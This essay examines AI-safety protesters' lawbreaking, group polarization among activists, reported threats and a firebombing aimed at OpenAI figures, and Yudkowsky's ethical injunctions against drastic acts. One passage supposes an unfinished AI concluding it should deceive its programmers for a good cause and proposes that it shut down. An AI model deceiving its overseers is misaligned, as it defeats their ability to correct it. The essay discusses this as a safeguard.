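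Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, denied in *The Authority of Law* (1979) that anyone in a liberal state has a right to civil disobedience. He argued that the law there already gives everyone an adequate share in politics, so a right to disobey would only give an extra share to those willing to break the law. Raz still thought that civil disobedience in a liberal state could sometimes be justified, but only if the particular act and its cause were good. This view does not excuse everyone who sincerely expects a catastrophe, but it requires deciding who is right.

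AI protesters can challenge Raz's assumption that everyone already has an adequate say in political decisions. *A Right to Break the Law?* (2023) defends his denial of a general right to break the law but argues for a narrower right based on correcting failures of democracy. This case does seem to involve such a failure, since a few American companies are making decisions that could affect everyone on Earth, and a PauseAI member in Utrecht has no vote in the United States. But a patient in Utrecht waiting for a cure that AI might help find has no vote there either, so both can complain of the same failure.

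Lefkowitz's version fits AI protesters well in one respect. If superintelligence is only a few years away, they have little time to persuade a majority by ordinary means, which is one of the disadvantages his right is supposed to correct. But Stop AI undermines its claim to this right by arguing that most Americans already agree with it. Brownlee points out that Lefkowitz's right belongs to minorities, and that it isn't clear whether people count as a minority when their view is popular but has not become law.

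Pizzato's more general criticism is that Lefkowitz shows why public disobedience is useful for democratic debate, but not why its usefulness should defeat the duty to obey the law. Pizzato considers a repair in which the duty to obey comes from a deeper duty to support arrangements that protect people's rights. Where such arrangements are missing, breaking the law might help to establish them. A protester could argue that a state which lets companies risk everyone's life lacks such an arrangement. Pizzato accepts that disobedience sometimes fulfils the deeper duty, but this doesn't amount to a general right, because disobedience does so only if the arrangement really is missing and the protest helps to create it. Tilson could have used the same argument, because she believed that the state was failing to protect the unborn.

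## Are those most willing to break the law worse judges of the risk?

A protester who decides for herself that her evidence is good enough may be an unusually poor judge of it. Nobody seems to have tested whether people who blockade AI companies estimate the danger worse than people who stay at home, but there are two ways this could happen. In *self-selection*, the people with the highest estimates or the greatest taste for confrontation volunteer, so a blockade can be full of alarmed people even if nobody has changed her mind. In *group polarization*, like-minded people who discuss a matter together come to hold more extreme views than they started with, which can happen even in a group that people joined by chance.

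### Who volunteers

Suppose a campaign against AI has 2,000 members, of whom 200 put the chance of extinction at 90% and 1,800 put it at 10%. The average estimate is 18%. If 5% of the alarmed members and 0.5% of the others join a blockade, ten alarmed members and nine others take part. The other 190 alarmed members stay at home, but the blockaders' average estimate is still about 52%. A blockader who judges the campaign by the people beside her will think its members far more worried than they are.

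A taste for confrontation has a different effect, because someone who has it may have blocked doors over other causes for years. According to *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026), Reichstadter held a two-week hunger strike over climate change outside a Florida mayor's offices in April 2022. That June he spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington, D.C., to protest the overturning of *Roe v. Wade*. Kaufmyn had been protesting for decades when she sat down outside OpenAI. Their blockades may be better evidence of how they respond to a danger than of how large they think it is.

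That is a reason to doubt their choice of tactics more than their forecast. In the experiments on extreme tactics, the political activists expected to win support with methods that lost it, which is some evidence for doubting the tactics.

Those most willing to break the law may also be worse in general at judging how sure to be. For *Metacognitive Failure as a Feature of Those Holding Radical Beliefs* (2018), Max Rollwage, Raymond Dolan and Stephen Fleming asked about 800 people to judge which of two patches contained more dots and to rate how sure they were. People with radical political views, on the left or the right, got about as many answers right as everyone else. But they were worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, and they adjusted their confidence less when they saw further evidence. The differences were modest, and the researchers measured radicalism with questionnaires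 about politics. A person can think AI very dangerous, or be willing to block a door, without being dogmatic in the way those questionnaires measure.

### What talking does to a group

*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007) describes an experiment that David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie ran in 2005 with 63 people from two Colorado cities, mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs. They screened participants to make sure they fitted their city's reputation, then divided them into ten small groups, each from a single city. Everyone first gave an anonymous opinion, on a ten-point scale, on three proposals: an international treaty on global warming, affirmative action for disadvantaged groups, and civil unions for same-sex couples. The groups then discussed each proposal for about 15 minutes, and each tried to agree on an answer. Afterwards the members gave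 their opinions anonymously again.

The Boulder groups became more liberal on all three subjects and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative, so the two cities ended further apart. The change was clearest on the treaty, where support in Colorado Springs fell from about 5 out of 10 to about 3. Boulder started above 9 and had little room to rise. People also agreed more with the rest of their group than before, even in anonymous answers, so they weren't just being polite.

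Psychologists have two main explanations. The first is that members of a like-minded group share a one-sided pool of arguments. Suppose there are ten equally good arguments for a claim and ten against it. Each argument for it multiplies a person's odds by 1.5, and each argument against it divides them by 1.5, so anyone who knew all twenty would put the claim's probability at 50%.

1. Six people who lean the same way each know three arguments in favour and one against, picked at random. Each of them has a credence of about 69%.
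2. They meet and tell each other everything they know.
3. On average, the group now knows about 8.8 of the arguments in favour and 4.7 of those against.
4. Each member's credence rises to about 84%.

Everyone in this example responded sensibly to what she heard, but moved further from the 50% that the full set of arguments supports. If six people who leaned the other way had joined the meeting, the twelve would have ended at about 50% on average.

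The second explanation is social comparison. People like to hold the opinion their group admires at least as firmly as other members do. A woman who considers herself very worried about AI because she puts the chance of extinction at 30% may join a group whose members say 90%. To still count as very worried, she has to raise her estimate, even if nobody gives her a new argument. Some experiments have found a small shift in opinion when people learned only what others in the group thought. Daniel Isenberg's 1986 review of the research found support for both explanations, with the exchange of arguments usually having the larger effect.

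Becoming surer after a discussion can be reasonable. Two doctors who have each noticed a different symptom of the same illness should both be more confident once they compare notes. Growing confidence is a mistake when the group lacks the arguments on one side, or when its members count the same argument again each time someone repeats it. Schkade and colleagues' experiment can't show which city moved closer to the truth, and it had no mixed groups for comparison. The political scientist James Fishkin, who organises discussions among random samples of citizens with balanced briefing papers and trained moderators, has not found that these groups regularly polarize. When concerned and sceptical forecasters debated AI in 2023, their estimates moved slightly closer together.

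Stop AI published its figure of more than 99% in 2024, the year it was founded, so long discussion inside the group can't have produced it. More likely, the group drew people who already thought the risk was high, although the founders' time in PauseAI, among others who feared AI, may also have influenced them. Stop AI's members have, however, been one-sided about the value of blockades since the group split from PauseAI, and discussion among people who already agree tends to harden their views.

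### Two cases involving threats or violence

Some critics think such groups can drive people to violence. Techdirt argues that the social dynamics of "AI doomerism" turn abstract fears into real threats against the people who build AI, and cites Sam Kirchner, Stop AI's other founder, as an example.

In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an internal alert about a Stop AI activist. According to the alert, which Techdirt describes from Wired's reporting, he had expressed interest in physically harming employees and might have tried to acquire weapons. Stop AI then identified him as Kirchner. It accused him of assaulting a member who refused to give him access to its funds, repeated its commitment to nonviolence, and said it had expelled him and told the police of its concerns. By then he had disappeared. Futurism reported that members found his apartment empty and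 learned that police had issued a warning describing him as armed and dangerous. It also reported that he had told one member the "nonviolence ship has sailed for me".

No court has ruled on these accusations and warnings. Members of Stop AI told reporters that they didn't consider Kirchner a danger to the public and were more worried about his health. Friends said that he had often promised nonviolence and that they had believed him. They also said that he was under strain from his conviction that AI would almost certainly kill everyone soon, and that he often talked about the possibility that it would kill his sister.

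Prosecutors allege that on 10 April 2026 Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas, threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, setting a gate alight, then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Nobody was hurt. *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, alleges that he was carrying a document that called for the killing of AI executives and listed names and addresses. Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026) reported that, according to the authorities, he wrote in the document that he had to "lead by example and show that I am fully sincere". If he did, he was offering sincerity as a reason for violence.

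The man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home faces eight state charges, including two of attempted murder, and two federal charges. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges in May. His public defender, Diamond Ward, said that he had publicly supported peaceful measures against the danger of AI and that the attack came from "a mental health crisis and not any desire to harm", according to WTOP News' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026). Prosecutors say he planned the attack for weeks. Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home* reported that Judge Kenneth Wine, ruling only on bail, kept him in jail after finding clear and convincing evidence that he was a danger to the public, while accepting that he might be seriously mentally ill.

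Maxwell (2026) reported in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* that in June police were trying to identify a woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout, and who they thought might be a co-conspirator. The latest publicly reported hearing was on 8 July. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that he had a diagnosis that could make him eligible for diversion (treatment instead of prosecution), but that his lawyers were not seeking it at that time. Ward said he had been suffering from acute psychosis. The court set 19 August for a preliminary hearing, where a judge decides whether there is enough evidence for a trial.

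PauseAI said that Moreno-Gama had no role in the group. He had joined its public Discord forum about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages. PauseAI said none of them explicitly called for violence, although it had flagged one as "ambiguous". The Decoder's *Molotov suspect who attacked Sam Altman's home* (2026) quotes a message from early December, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act", and reports that a moderator warned him that calls for violence would lead to a ban. He also published six long essays on his own between January and March, including one about people who are willing to kill for their ideas. Someone who posts in a forum every few weeks has had little of the face-to-face discussion that polarized the groups in Colorado, so the forum is a weak explanation for what he is accused of, and his reading and his illness may explain more.

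Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Fortune (2026) that it is easy to conflate groups that want regulation or a pause with people who want to destroy technology by force. We also can't tell from the two cases how often fear of AI leads to violence. If 10,000 people think extinction is more likely than not, two cases amount to one in 5,000, and if a million people do, one in 500,000. We don't know which figure is closer. Nobody has compared the rate with the rate among other people of the same age and health, and it isn't certain that both cases belong in the count.

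### Ties and experience

Other evidence suggests that strength of belief is less closely tied to risk-taking than one might expect. In the summer of 1964, civil rights groups brought hundreds of mostly white students from the North to Mississippi to register Black voters and teach in temporary schools. In June, as the first students arrived, white supremacists murdered three civil rights workers. The sociologist Doug McAdam later found the application forms, and in *Recruitment to High-Risk Activism* (1986) he compared 720 accepted applicants who went with 239 who withdrew.

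Both groups had written about the cause with great conviction, so their beliefs didn't separate them. Those who went belonged to more organisations, had done more civil rights work before, and knew more of the other volunteers. Kaufmyn and Reichstadter, who have long records of protest, fit this pattern. The spread of Reichstadter's hunger strike outside Anthropic fits it too. Morgan reports that it inspired the film-maker Michaël Trazzi to begin his own outside Google DeepMind's London office days later.

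McAdam's study compared only people who had applied to spend a dangerous summer in Mississippi, so their beliefs had already led them to volunteer. High estimates of the risk may similarly help to explain who joins an AI protest group but not who in the group gets arrested. His result also partly supports the worry about polarization, because people with close friends in a movement hear its arguments most often and have the most to lose by disagreeing.

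Many people with high estimates never break the law. About 410 researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey gave at least a 25% chance of catastrophe, while police arrested four people at Anthropic's door. Even if every blockader's estimate were very high, a high estimate alone would be a poor predictor of who will join a blockade.

### Who goes to work for the companies

Anyone who discounts the protesters' judgement on these grounds has to discount the judgement of AI companies' staff too, because they are also self-selected. A researcher who thinks there is a 60% chance that her employer's work will kill everyone has a strong reason to refuse the job, or to leave it as Coxon did. Most of those who stay presumably think the risk is lower, tolerate more risk, or believe they can reduce it from inside. Each time a worried colleague leaves, the average estimate among those who remain falls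 a little, although none of them has learned anything new about AI.

Discussion can then influence the people who remain. They spend their days with colleagues who made the same choice, they hear arguments for building AI more often than arguments for stopping, and many own shares that gain value if the work continues. Schkade and colleagues' results should apply to an AI company at least as well as to a protest group. Groups in the experiment had 15 minutes to discuss each subject, while a company's staff have years.

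The people who end up working at AI companies don't all give low estimates of the risk. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and, reportedly, Marcus Williams of OpenAI have given high ones, and safety teams attract people who are worried. But someone who holds a high estimate and works at a leading AI company must be quite confident that her presence helps, much as a blockader is confident that her blockade does. Neither is well placed to judge whether that confidence is deserved.

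Employees know things that protesters don't, such as what unreleased systems can do, so their judgement is still valuable. But employees chose the work, just as protesters chose the blockade, so employees' calm and protesters' alarm are both weak evidence about whether the work is safe.

### What a group can do about it

People who live directly below a dam are more likely to join a campaign to repair it than people who live on the hill. These campaigners select themselves, meet every week, and are probably more frightened than the average resident. The dam may still be cracked, which an engineer could check, and the campaigners may have noticed the crack first because they live closest. Similarly, some of those who worry most about AI may worry because they know the arguments better, as the experts in Field's survey suggest. Self-selection is a reason to give campaigners' alarm less weight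 as evidence and to ask somebody from outside, but it doesn't refute their estimate.

Nobody can inspect superintelligence, because it doesn't exist yet, so a protest group has to make do with checks on its own judgement. Several would be cheap:

- New members could privately write down a dated estimate before their first meeting, and repeat it every six months. If the estimates rise while nothing important has changed in AI, the group has probably polarized.
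- The group could vote on each blockade by secret ballot, with members writing down their reasons before anyone speaks. This would weaken the pull of social comparison.
- It could invite real sceptics to its meetings. Asking a member to play the sceptic seems to work less well. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), found that people who faced someone merely playing the part tended to think up more support for their original opinion.
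- Before a blockade, members could forecast results that they will be able to check, such as how newspapers will describe it or whether a friendly politician will distance herself. After ten blockades they would have a record of their judgement about tactics, which they can never have about extinction.
- People who have left could explain why to somebody who wasn't involved in the quarrel. They know the group's arguments and no longer have a reason to please it.

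These checks work only if the group is willing to act on an unwelcome result. A member who expects superintelligence within a year may resent spending an evening on ballots and forecasts, and the more certain a group is of its estimate, the less need it will see for the checks. An outside adviser the members trust, perhaps someone from PauseAI who shares their fear but rejects their methods, could at least ask to see the results.

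Groups also need a plan for members who talk of violence or seem to be in crisis. Stop AI says it went to the police about Kirchner. About four months before the alleged attack, a moderator on PauseAI's forum warned Moreno-Gama. The warning enforced the rule against calls for violence but couldn't show whether he was ill. A volunteer who reads a stranger's occasional messages has little chance of judging that, but could have a named person to ask, such as a mental health professional outside the movement.

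## Should people distrust their own reasoning when it recommends drastic acts?

A group can check a member's reasoning only if she shares it, so someone who makes up her mind in private needs a safeguard that works without other people. One candidate is an *ethical injunction*, a rule against doing certain things even when she concludes that the good results justify them. Alignment Forum's *Ethical injunction* uses the example of robbing a bank to give the money to a good cause.

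Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed such rules in October 2008. He is probably the best-known advocate of the view that superintelligence would kill everyone, so he wasn't writing for people who think little is at stake.

### Why good reasons can mislead

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, writes that revolutionaries often sincerely believe they are better than the corrupt rulers they want to replace, and then become corrupt themselves. He suspects this tendency evolved because people who honestly believed they were seizing power for the good of the tribe, and then used it for themselves, left more descendants. A person can therefore sincerely intend an act to help others and be badly wrong about who will benefit.

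He compares the human brain to faulty computer hardware. People don't recognize its mistakes because they check their reasoning with the same faulty brain. This is why his oddly worded rule tells people not to cheat to seize power for the good of the tribe "even when it would provide a net benefit to the tribe". If the rule allowed exceptions for real benefits, everyone who thought their plan had one would claim an exception.

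Yudkowsky also thinks that some kinds of act occasionally go disastrously wrong in ways nobody included in the calculation. A useful lie, for instance, may need many more lies to protect it. So even a completely unselfish person can leave the worst outcomes out of the calculation.

He illustrates the rule with an unfinished AI. Its programmers might design it to shut down if it ever concludes that it should deceive them for a good cause. That conclusion is much more likely to come from a fault in its goals than from a real need for deception. The AI must also shut down without reconsidering, because the fault would affect its second thoughts too.

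The story about evolution is speculative, but the rule depends only on people usually being wrong when they conclude that a drastic act is justified. This can be true even of people with good judgement.

### How often a conviction is right

Suppose that 1 situation in 1,000 truly calls for a drastic act. A woman recognises 90% of those, but she also wrongly sees such a need in 5% of the other situations. Over 100,000 situations:

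1. A drastic act is right in 100 of them, and she recognises 90.
2. It is wrong in the other 99,900, but she thinks it is right in 4,995.
3. She is therefore convinced 5,085 times and right 90 times, or about 1.8% of the time.

She judges about 95% of all situations correctly, yet when she feels sure that this is the exception, she is nearly always mistaken.

Thinking again would not help her much, because she would be using the same information and the same fears, and would mostly repeat any mistake she made the first time. If each new look were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent, a second "yes" would raise the chance that she is right to about 24%, and a third to about 85%. Asking two strangers would help much more than asking two friends from her protest group.

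The calculation alone doesn't show whether she should act, because a rare success might be worth many failures. In this example there are about 56 wrong acts for every right one, so acting on her convictions would still do good overall if a right act did more than 56 times as much good as a wrong one did harm. A protester who thinks 8 billion lives are at stake will say that it does.

But a drastic act can backfire, just as a sit-in can. If a mistaken attack on an AI company makes governments less willing to regulate AI, it does harm on the same scale as the good a successful one would do. If such convictions are right only 2% of the time, having one is then a strong reason not to act.

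### Rules for people who aren't archangels

The British philosopher R. M. Hare had worked out a similar position in *Moral Thinking* (1981). Hare was a utilitarian who judged acts by how well they satisfied everyone's preferences overall. He imagined an archangel with unlimited knowledge, no bias and instant reasoning, who could work out the best act in each case. People who lack these gifts need simple principles, such as not lying and not killing, that they follow without calculating. Hare called following such principles the *intuitive* level of moral thinking. At the *critical* level, people reason more as the archangel would, to choose the principles and to decide what to do when they conflict.

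Yudkowsky similarly describes his refusal to let ends justify means as "consequentialist reasoning at one meta-level up". Both men think consequences are what matter, and that people get better consequences by not calculating them case by case. Yudkowsky puts more weight on timing, and thinks the worst time to ask whether one has outgrown a rule is when one badly wants to break it.

In 1956 the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart called it superstitious rule worship to keep a rule when you know that breaking it will have better results this time. But his example was someone with perfect faith in the impartiality of her calculations, and Yudkowsky thinks nobody is entitled to that faith.

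This also explains Yudkowsky's answer to the trolley problem, in which pushing one person in front of a train is certain to save five others. He replies that a human being can't have that certainty. He admits that this is partly a dodge, because life does force some such choices on people, and every legal system jails some innocent people in order to jail the guilty. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that a radicalised young man might apply trolley reasoning to an AI company and see burning its chief executive's house as the lesser evil. But unlike the push in the puzzle, a fire in San Francisco isn't guaranteed to save anyone.

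Holden Karnofsky, then a leader of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, raised a different worry in *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* (2022). EA is effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. Karnofsky wrote that maximising one thing means setting everything else aside for it, which is a terrible idea unless you are sure it is the right thing. He imagined that 80% of effective altruists thought their theory supported honesty and 20% thought it didn't. The dishonest minority could make the whole community untrustworthy, which would give the others less reason to stay honest.

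Karnofsky thought that the movement mostly avoided this because its members were moderate people. Manheim (2022) replied in *"Doing Good Best" isn't the EA ideal* that the maximising attitude was already causing substantial damage. Two months later the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the movement's biggest donors, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. People dispute whether he took customers' money for the sake of good causes, which weakens the case as evidence against maximising. Karnofsky nevertheless said afterwards that he would now write less reassuringly.

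A protester's reasoning can mislead her even if her extinction estimate is right. If lowering the risk is her only aim, she will care about telling journalists the truth, or leaving office staff a way out in a fire, only when it helps the campaign. A person with several aims would notice more of what could go wrong.

### "If you really believed it"

Critics sometimes argue that people who say they expect extinction can't mean it, because they behave so calmly. Goedecke, in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, reports the common version of this argument, that a true believer would be bombing data centres instead of posting on Twitter. Internet of Bugs, in *AI Doomer Doublethink*, presents the believers' argument as a series of steps ending in a demand for a ban, and comments that they "wisely stop here".

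Goedecke answers that AI researchers have been writing about this fear since the mid-2000s, long before it could have helped sell anything. The charge also wrongly treats nonviolence as evidence that people don't believe what they say. Millions of people feared nuclear war in the 1950s without attacking anybody, and most people who think abortion is killing have never attacked a clinic.

Yudkowsky replies in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, published three days after the attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026, that violence would not work. He compares it to a parent killing puppies because a child has terminal cancer. However certain the parent is of the diagnosis, "killing puppies doesn't cure cancer". He argues that a ban on superintelligence has to hold everywhere, since a system built in Iceland could kill people in California. If Demis Hassabis tried to shut down Google DeepMind,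 its owners would replace him. If one company collapsed, its rivals would buy the chips it no longer needed. Stopping 5% of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death rather than save 5% of humanity.

A commenter objected that puppies have no connection with cancer, whereas Altman has some influence on AI. He thought a fairer comparison would be killing smokers to stop one's daughter's cancer from returning. That comparison leads to the same conclusion but makes the attacker's mistake easier to understand.

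Yudkowsky is also too quick to dismiss delay. Many people in the movement think that even a few months would be valuable, because governments could use them to negotiate. They could accept everything Yudkowsky says about replaceable companies and still believe that an attack would gain time. The better reply is that attacks would probably lose more time than they gained, because they would make people who want a treaty look dangerous.

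The evidence that violent protest fails is reasonable but not conclusive. One commenter who had reviewed the research on protest was 80% confident that violent protests don't work and 90% confident that peaceful ones do, but only 40% confident that violent ones backfire. Another replied that successful violent groups frighten people out of calling them violent, and that few researchers would want to publish a paper showing that violence works. A determined person could also persuade himself by misusing Simpson and colleagues' finding that violent tactics may help a movement's moderates. That finding rests on a difference of a few points on a survey scale, which is far from evidence that violence would save lives.

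The argument that violence wouldn't work restrains only people who accept it. A rule against violence also restrains someone who thinks he has found an exception, who is the person most in need of restraint. The movement needs both the argument and the rule, because an outsider who hears only the practical argument may wonder what its members would do if the facts changed.

### Trust and lawful force

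A rule also gives other people something to rely on. LessWrong's *Ethical injunction* uses the example of a murderer who confesses his plans to a priest. The priest could save a life by going to the police, but he has that chance only because priests never report confessions. If he made exceptions, he would soon hear no such confessions.

AI protest depends on trust in a similar way. Employees stop to talk to the people outside their offices, former researchers speak at rallies, and politicians meet campaigners because they expect no violence. If the movement allowed violence for good enough reasons, none of them could know which protester might soon decide the reasons were good enough.

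In a 2023 article for Time, Yudkowsky called for an international agreement to stop the development of dangerous AI, and wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Opponents have quoted him as calling for people to bomb data centres, or to use nuclear weapons on them. He says he wrote neither, and that he meant governments enforcing a treaty with conventional weapons after diplomacy had failed.

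Yudkowsky distinguishes force that people can predict and avoid, such as a fine for breaking a published law, from force that could come from anyone at any time. After the attack on Altman's home, the engineer John Alioto debated Liron Shapira about Yudkowsky's Time article. Alioto argued that the article was violent rhetoric that had helped to bring such attacks about, while Shapira thinks it only described how any strict treaty has to work (Shapira, in *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?*). Shapira has the better reading, because the article describes enforcing a treaty, and a man who throws a bottle of petrol at a house is not doing that.

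But people in government reason as fallibly as anyone else. Yudkowsky would have governments threaten North Korea with a conventional strike on an illegal data centre, even though it might respond with nuclear weapons. That is far more drastic than anything a protester has contemplated, and it would rest on the same contested forecast. A treaty would make a mistake less likely, because several governments would have to agree on it publicly and in advance. But they could still be wrong, and a country that never signed would have little reason to regard the strike as lawful.

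The movement's leaders condemned the April attack at once. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* that "nothing hurts your cause more". According to Transformer, people who follow AI closely were quick to condemn the attack, while many other social media users joked about it or asked where to donate towards bail. The rule against violence was evidently stronger among people who fear extinction than among strangers with a grudge against technology companies. Yudkowsky noticed that some opponents of regulation had been taunting believers for not being violent, and concluded that they did so because violence would help their side. Some of them may only have wanted to win an argument, but their taunts are still a poor reason to turn to violence.

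Taunts of this kind are also dangerous because, if violence counts as proof of belief, a desperate person has a motive for it unrelated to preventing extinction. According to the authorities, the man accused of the April attack wrote that he had to show he was "fully sincere". Karnofsky had already noticed that some effective altruists liked to show off how extreme they were willing to be.

### When the danger is real

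An injunction also binds a person who happens to be right. In the example with 100,000 situations, a woman who never commits a drastic act avoids 4,995 mistakes but also gives up 90 acts that would have been right. If one of those 90 would have saved humanity, the loss from following the rule is enormous.

Yudkowsky acknowledges a hard case. In 1944 Norwegian saboteurs sank a ferry carrying heavy water, which Germany wanted for its nuclear research. A watchman had caught them on board and let them go, believing they were hiding from the Gestapo. They chose not to warn him, and eighteen people died. Germany was probably not close to building a bomb, but Yudkowsky says he can't condemn the saboteurs. He also doubts he could endorse an injunction that held in every conceivable circumstance.

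The ferry sabotage gives little support to someone who wants to act alone, though. The saboteurs belonged to an organised resistance, had asked their superiors in London for approval, and were at war with an occupier who left them no courts or elections. AI protesters have courts, elections and a free press, even if all of them work slowly. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2026 essay cited Parliament's war against Charles I to argue that governments can be lawless and that people with no other recourse will defend themselves. This may be true, but it is an argument about tyranny, and it doesn't apply to a government whose legislature is merely slow.

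A subtler objection is that people are just as good at inventing reasons to do nothing. Someone who fears arrest, or hopes to work at an AI company, will find the case against protest unusually convincing. Yudkowsky accepts that a creature with the opposite bias, one that overestimated how much its selfish acts harmed others, would need the opposite rule. Distrusting one's own reasoning can't show which way to err. The reason to hold back from violence is that nobody can undo a death, while someone who holds back can still campaign later.

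This asymmetry is weaker for milder tactics. An Effective Altruism Forum member posting as Alistair asked why the community wasn't taking direct action, including civil disobedience, to pause AI. In December 2026, Pho described a gap between advocates' urgency and their tactics, which raises the same question. The gap probably comes partly from principle and partly from comfort, and an outsider can't easily tell the two apart.

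Some people extend this caution to lawful politics. Katja Grace, who runs the surveys of AI researchers, complains in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026) that people around her treat the public as a wild god whom it would be dangerous to wake. She thinks that involving the public is not very dangerous, and that regulating AI too little would be far worse than regulating it too much. She seems right that the injunction does not support this fear of involving the public, because Yudkowsky's argument is about killing, stealing and lying, and a campaign to inform voters is none of these.

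Hunger strikes are harder to classify. A hunger strike is legal and harms nobody else directly, so it involves no grab for power, but it can kill the striker, and no later evidence could reverse that. Elliot Callender, who is 22, was on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters on 2 December, according to Pho. He wants the company to stop using AI to improve AI and to spend its money lobbying for a treaty. He told Tom's Hardware (*Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*) that it would be bad press for Anthropic if he had to go more than 40 days. Reichstadter went without food for 30 days outside the same building in 2025 and, Morgan reports, won press coverage but no response from the company. People who share Callender's aims would do well to assume that anyone planning to risk his life for those aims has probably overestimated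 what it will achieve.

### Does the rule cover a sit-in?

The injunction clearly covers violence, but it is much less clear whether it covers open trespass, where protesters sit in a doorway and wait for the police.

The best case for including lawbreaking among the acts that call for this distrust starts from the protester's state of mind. She has decided that a law she expects others to obey doesn't bind her today because her cause is special, and people who reason like this nearly always argue for looser rules for themselves. She also benefits, since her friends will admire her and newspapers may quote her. The law is also an easy line to see, so a member of PauseAI never has to work out whether a particular blockade is justified, while a member of Stop AI has to trust her own or her group's judgement every time.

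The best case for exempting sit-ins from a rule against trusting one's own reasoning about drastic acts is that police, reporters and perhaps a jury will examine what the protester did and might correct her reasoning. She also bears many of the consequences herself, and her mistakes are smaller and easier to undo than those of someone who takes more drastic action. A rule that covered every illegal act would be too broad, because it would have kept Black students away from the lunch counters in 1960.

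Historically, justified sit-ins also seem to have been more common than justified killings, which affects how often a protester's belief that her act is justified would be right. The table shows how often it would be right if she recognised 90% of the situations that truly called for the act.

| Situations that truly call for the act | Wrongly sees a need in 5% of the rest | Wrongly sees a need in 30% of the rest |
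|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 3% |
| 1 in 10 | 67% | 25% |

Nobody knows which figures fit sit-ins at AI companies. People are probably much quicker to think that a sit-in is justified than that a killing is, so the right-hand column may be more realistic. Even with the most favourable figures in that column, three in four judgments that a sit-in is justified would be mistaken. But a justified sit-in would then only have to do three times as much good as an unjustified one did harm, instead of 56 times.

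I think the case against a flat prohibition is stronger, as long as the sit-in is short, harms nobody and ends when the police arrive. A protester should still distrust her own enthusiasm, but she can respond by consulting others, as the principle of conformity recommends. The case weakens when protesters hide their identities, because they lose the check that other people provide. It weakens further when they lock people in, or mean to keep a building shut until the company gives up, because they are then imposing their forecast on others by force.

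Stop AI has described its blockades as a way both to draw attention and to halt development. KTVU reported that Reichstadter called at the November protest for "collective action to end this development", which is consistent with either aim.

### The companies' reasoning

Protesters can argue that AI companies should distrust their own reasoning too. The industry's case for letting AI improve itself, as Tom's Hardware summarises it, is that if one laboratory or country stops, another will carry on, perhaps one with fewer scruples. On this reasoning, a company that admits the danger builds the technology anyway, for everyone's good, and becomes extremely rich and powerful in the process. Yudkowsky's warning about seizing power for the good of the tribe fits that company far better than it fits a sit-in.

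Some AI companies and their leaders have been frank about the danger. According to Gizmodo, Altman said in 2015 that AI would "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. He may have been half joking. Anthropic acknowledged in its share-sale documents that it would be unsafe to let AI systems design their successors unsupervised, IBTimes UK reports. Yudkowsky thinks the industry selects founders who can't take such warnings seriously, because anyone who could would not be running an AI company.

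AI companies can answer that their work is legal and might turn out well, whereas a firebomb can only do damage. Legality matters, but a rule against drastic acts isn't limited to illegal ones, and few acts are more drastic than building something one believes could kill everyone. The possible benefits matter too, but they are also why the argument for going ahead is so tempting.

The claim about rivals is harder to dismiss, because Yudkowsky accepts it. He says other researchers would replace any who quit, whether or not that excuses those who stay. Protesters can't rely on this fact to show that violence is futile and then ignore it when a company uses it to explain why stopping alone would be futile. They can reply that each company has this excuse only because the others use it too. If every developer refused to build a system it thought might kill everyone, whatever its rivals did, no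 developer could point to a rival. As in the priest's situation, a rule that seems harmful in a single case does good when everybody keeps it.

A company could adopt such a rule by announcing which warning signs would make it stop and giving an outsider the power to enforce that commitment. It would have to do this before the signs appeared, because afterward its executives would have a system worth billions of dollars and good reasons to think it was an exception.
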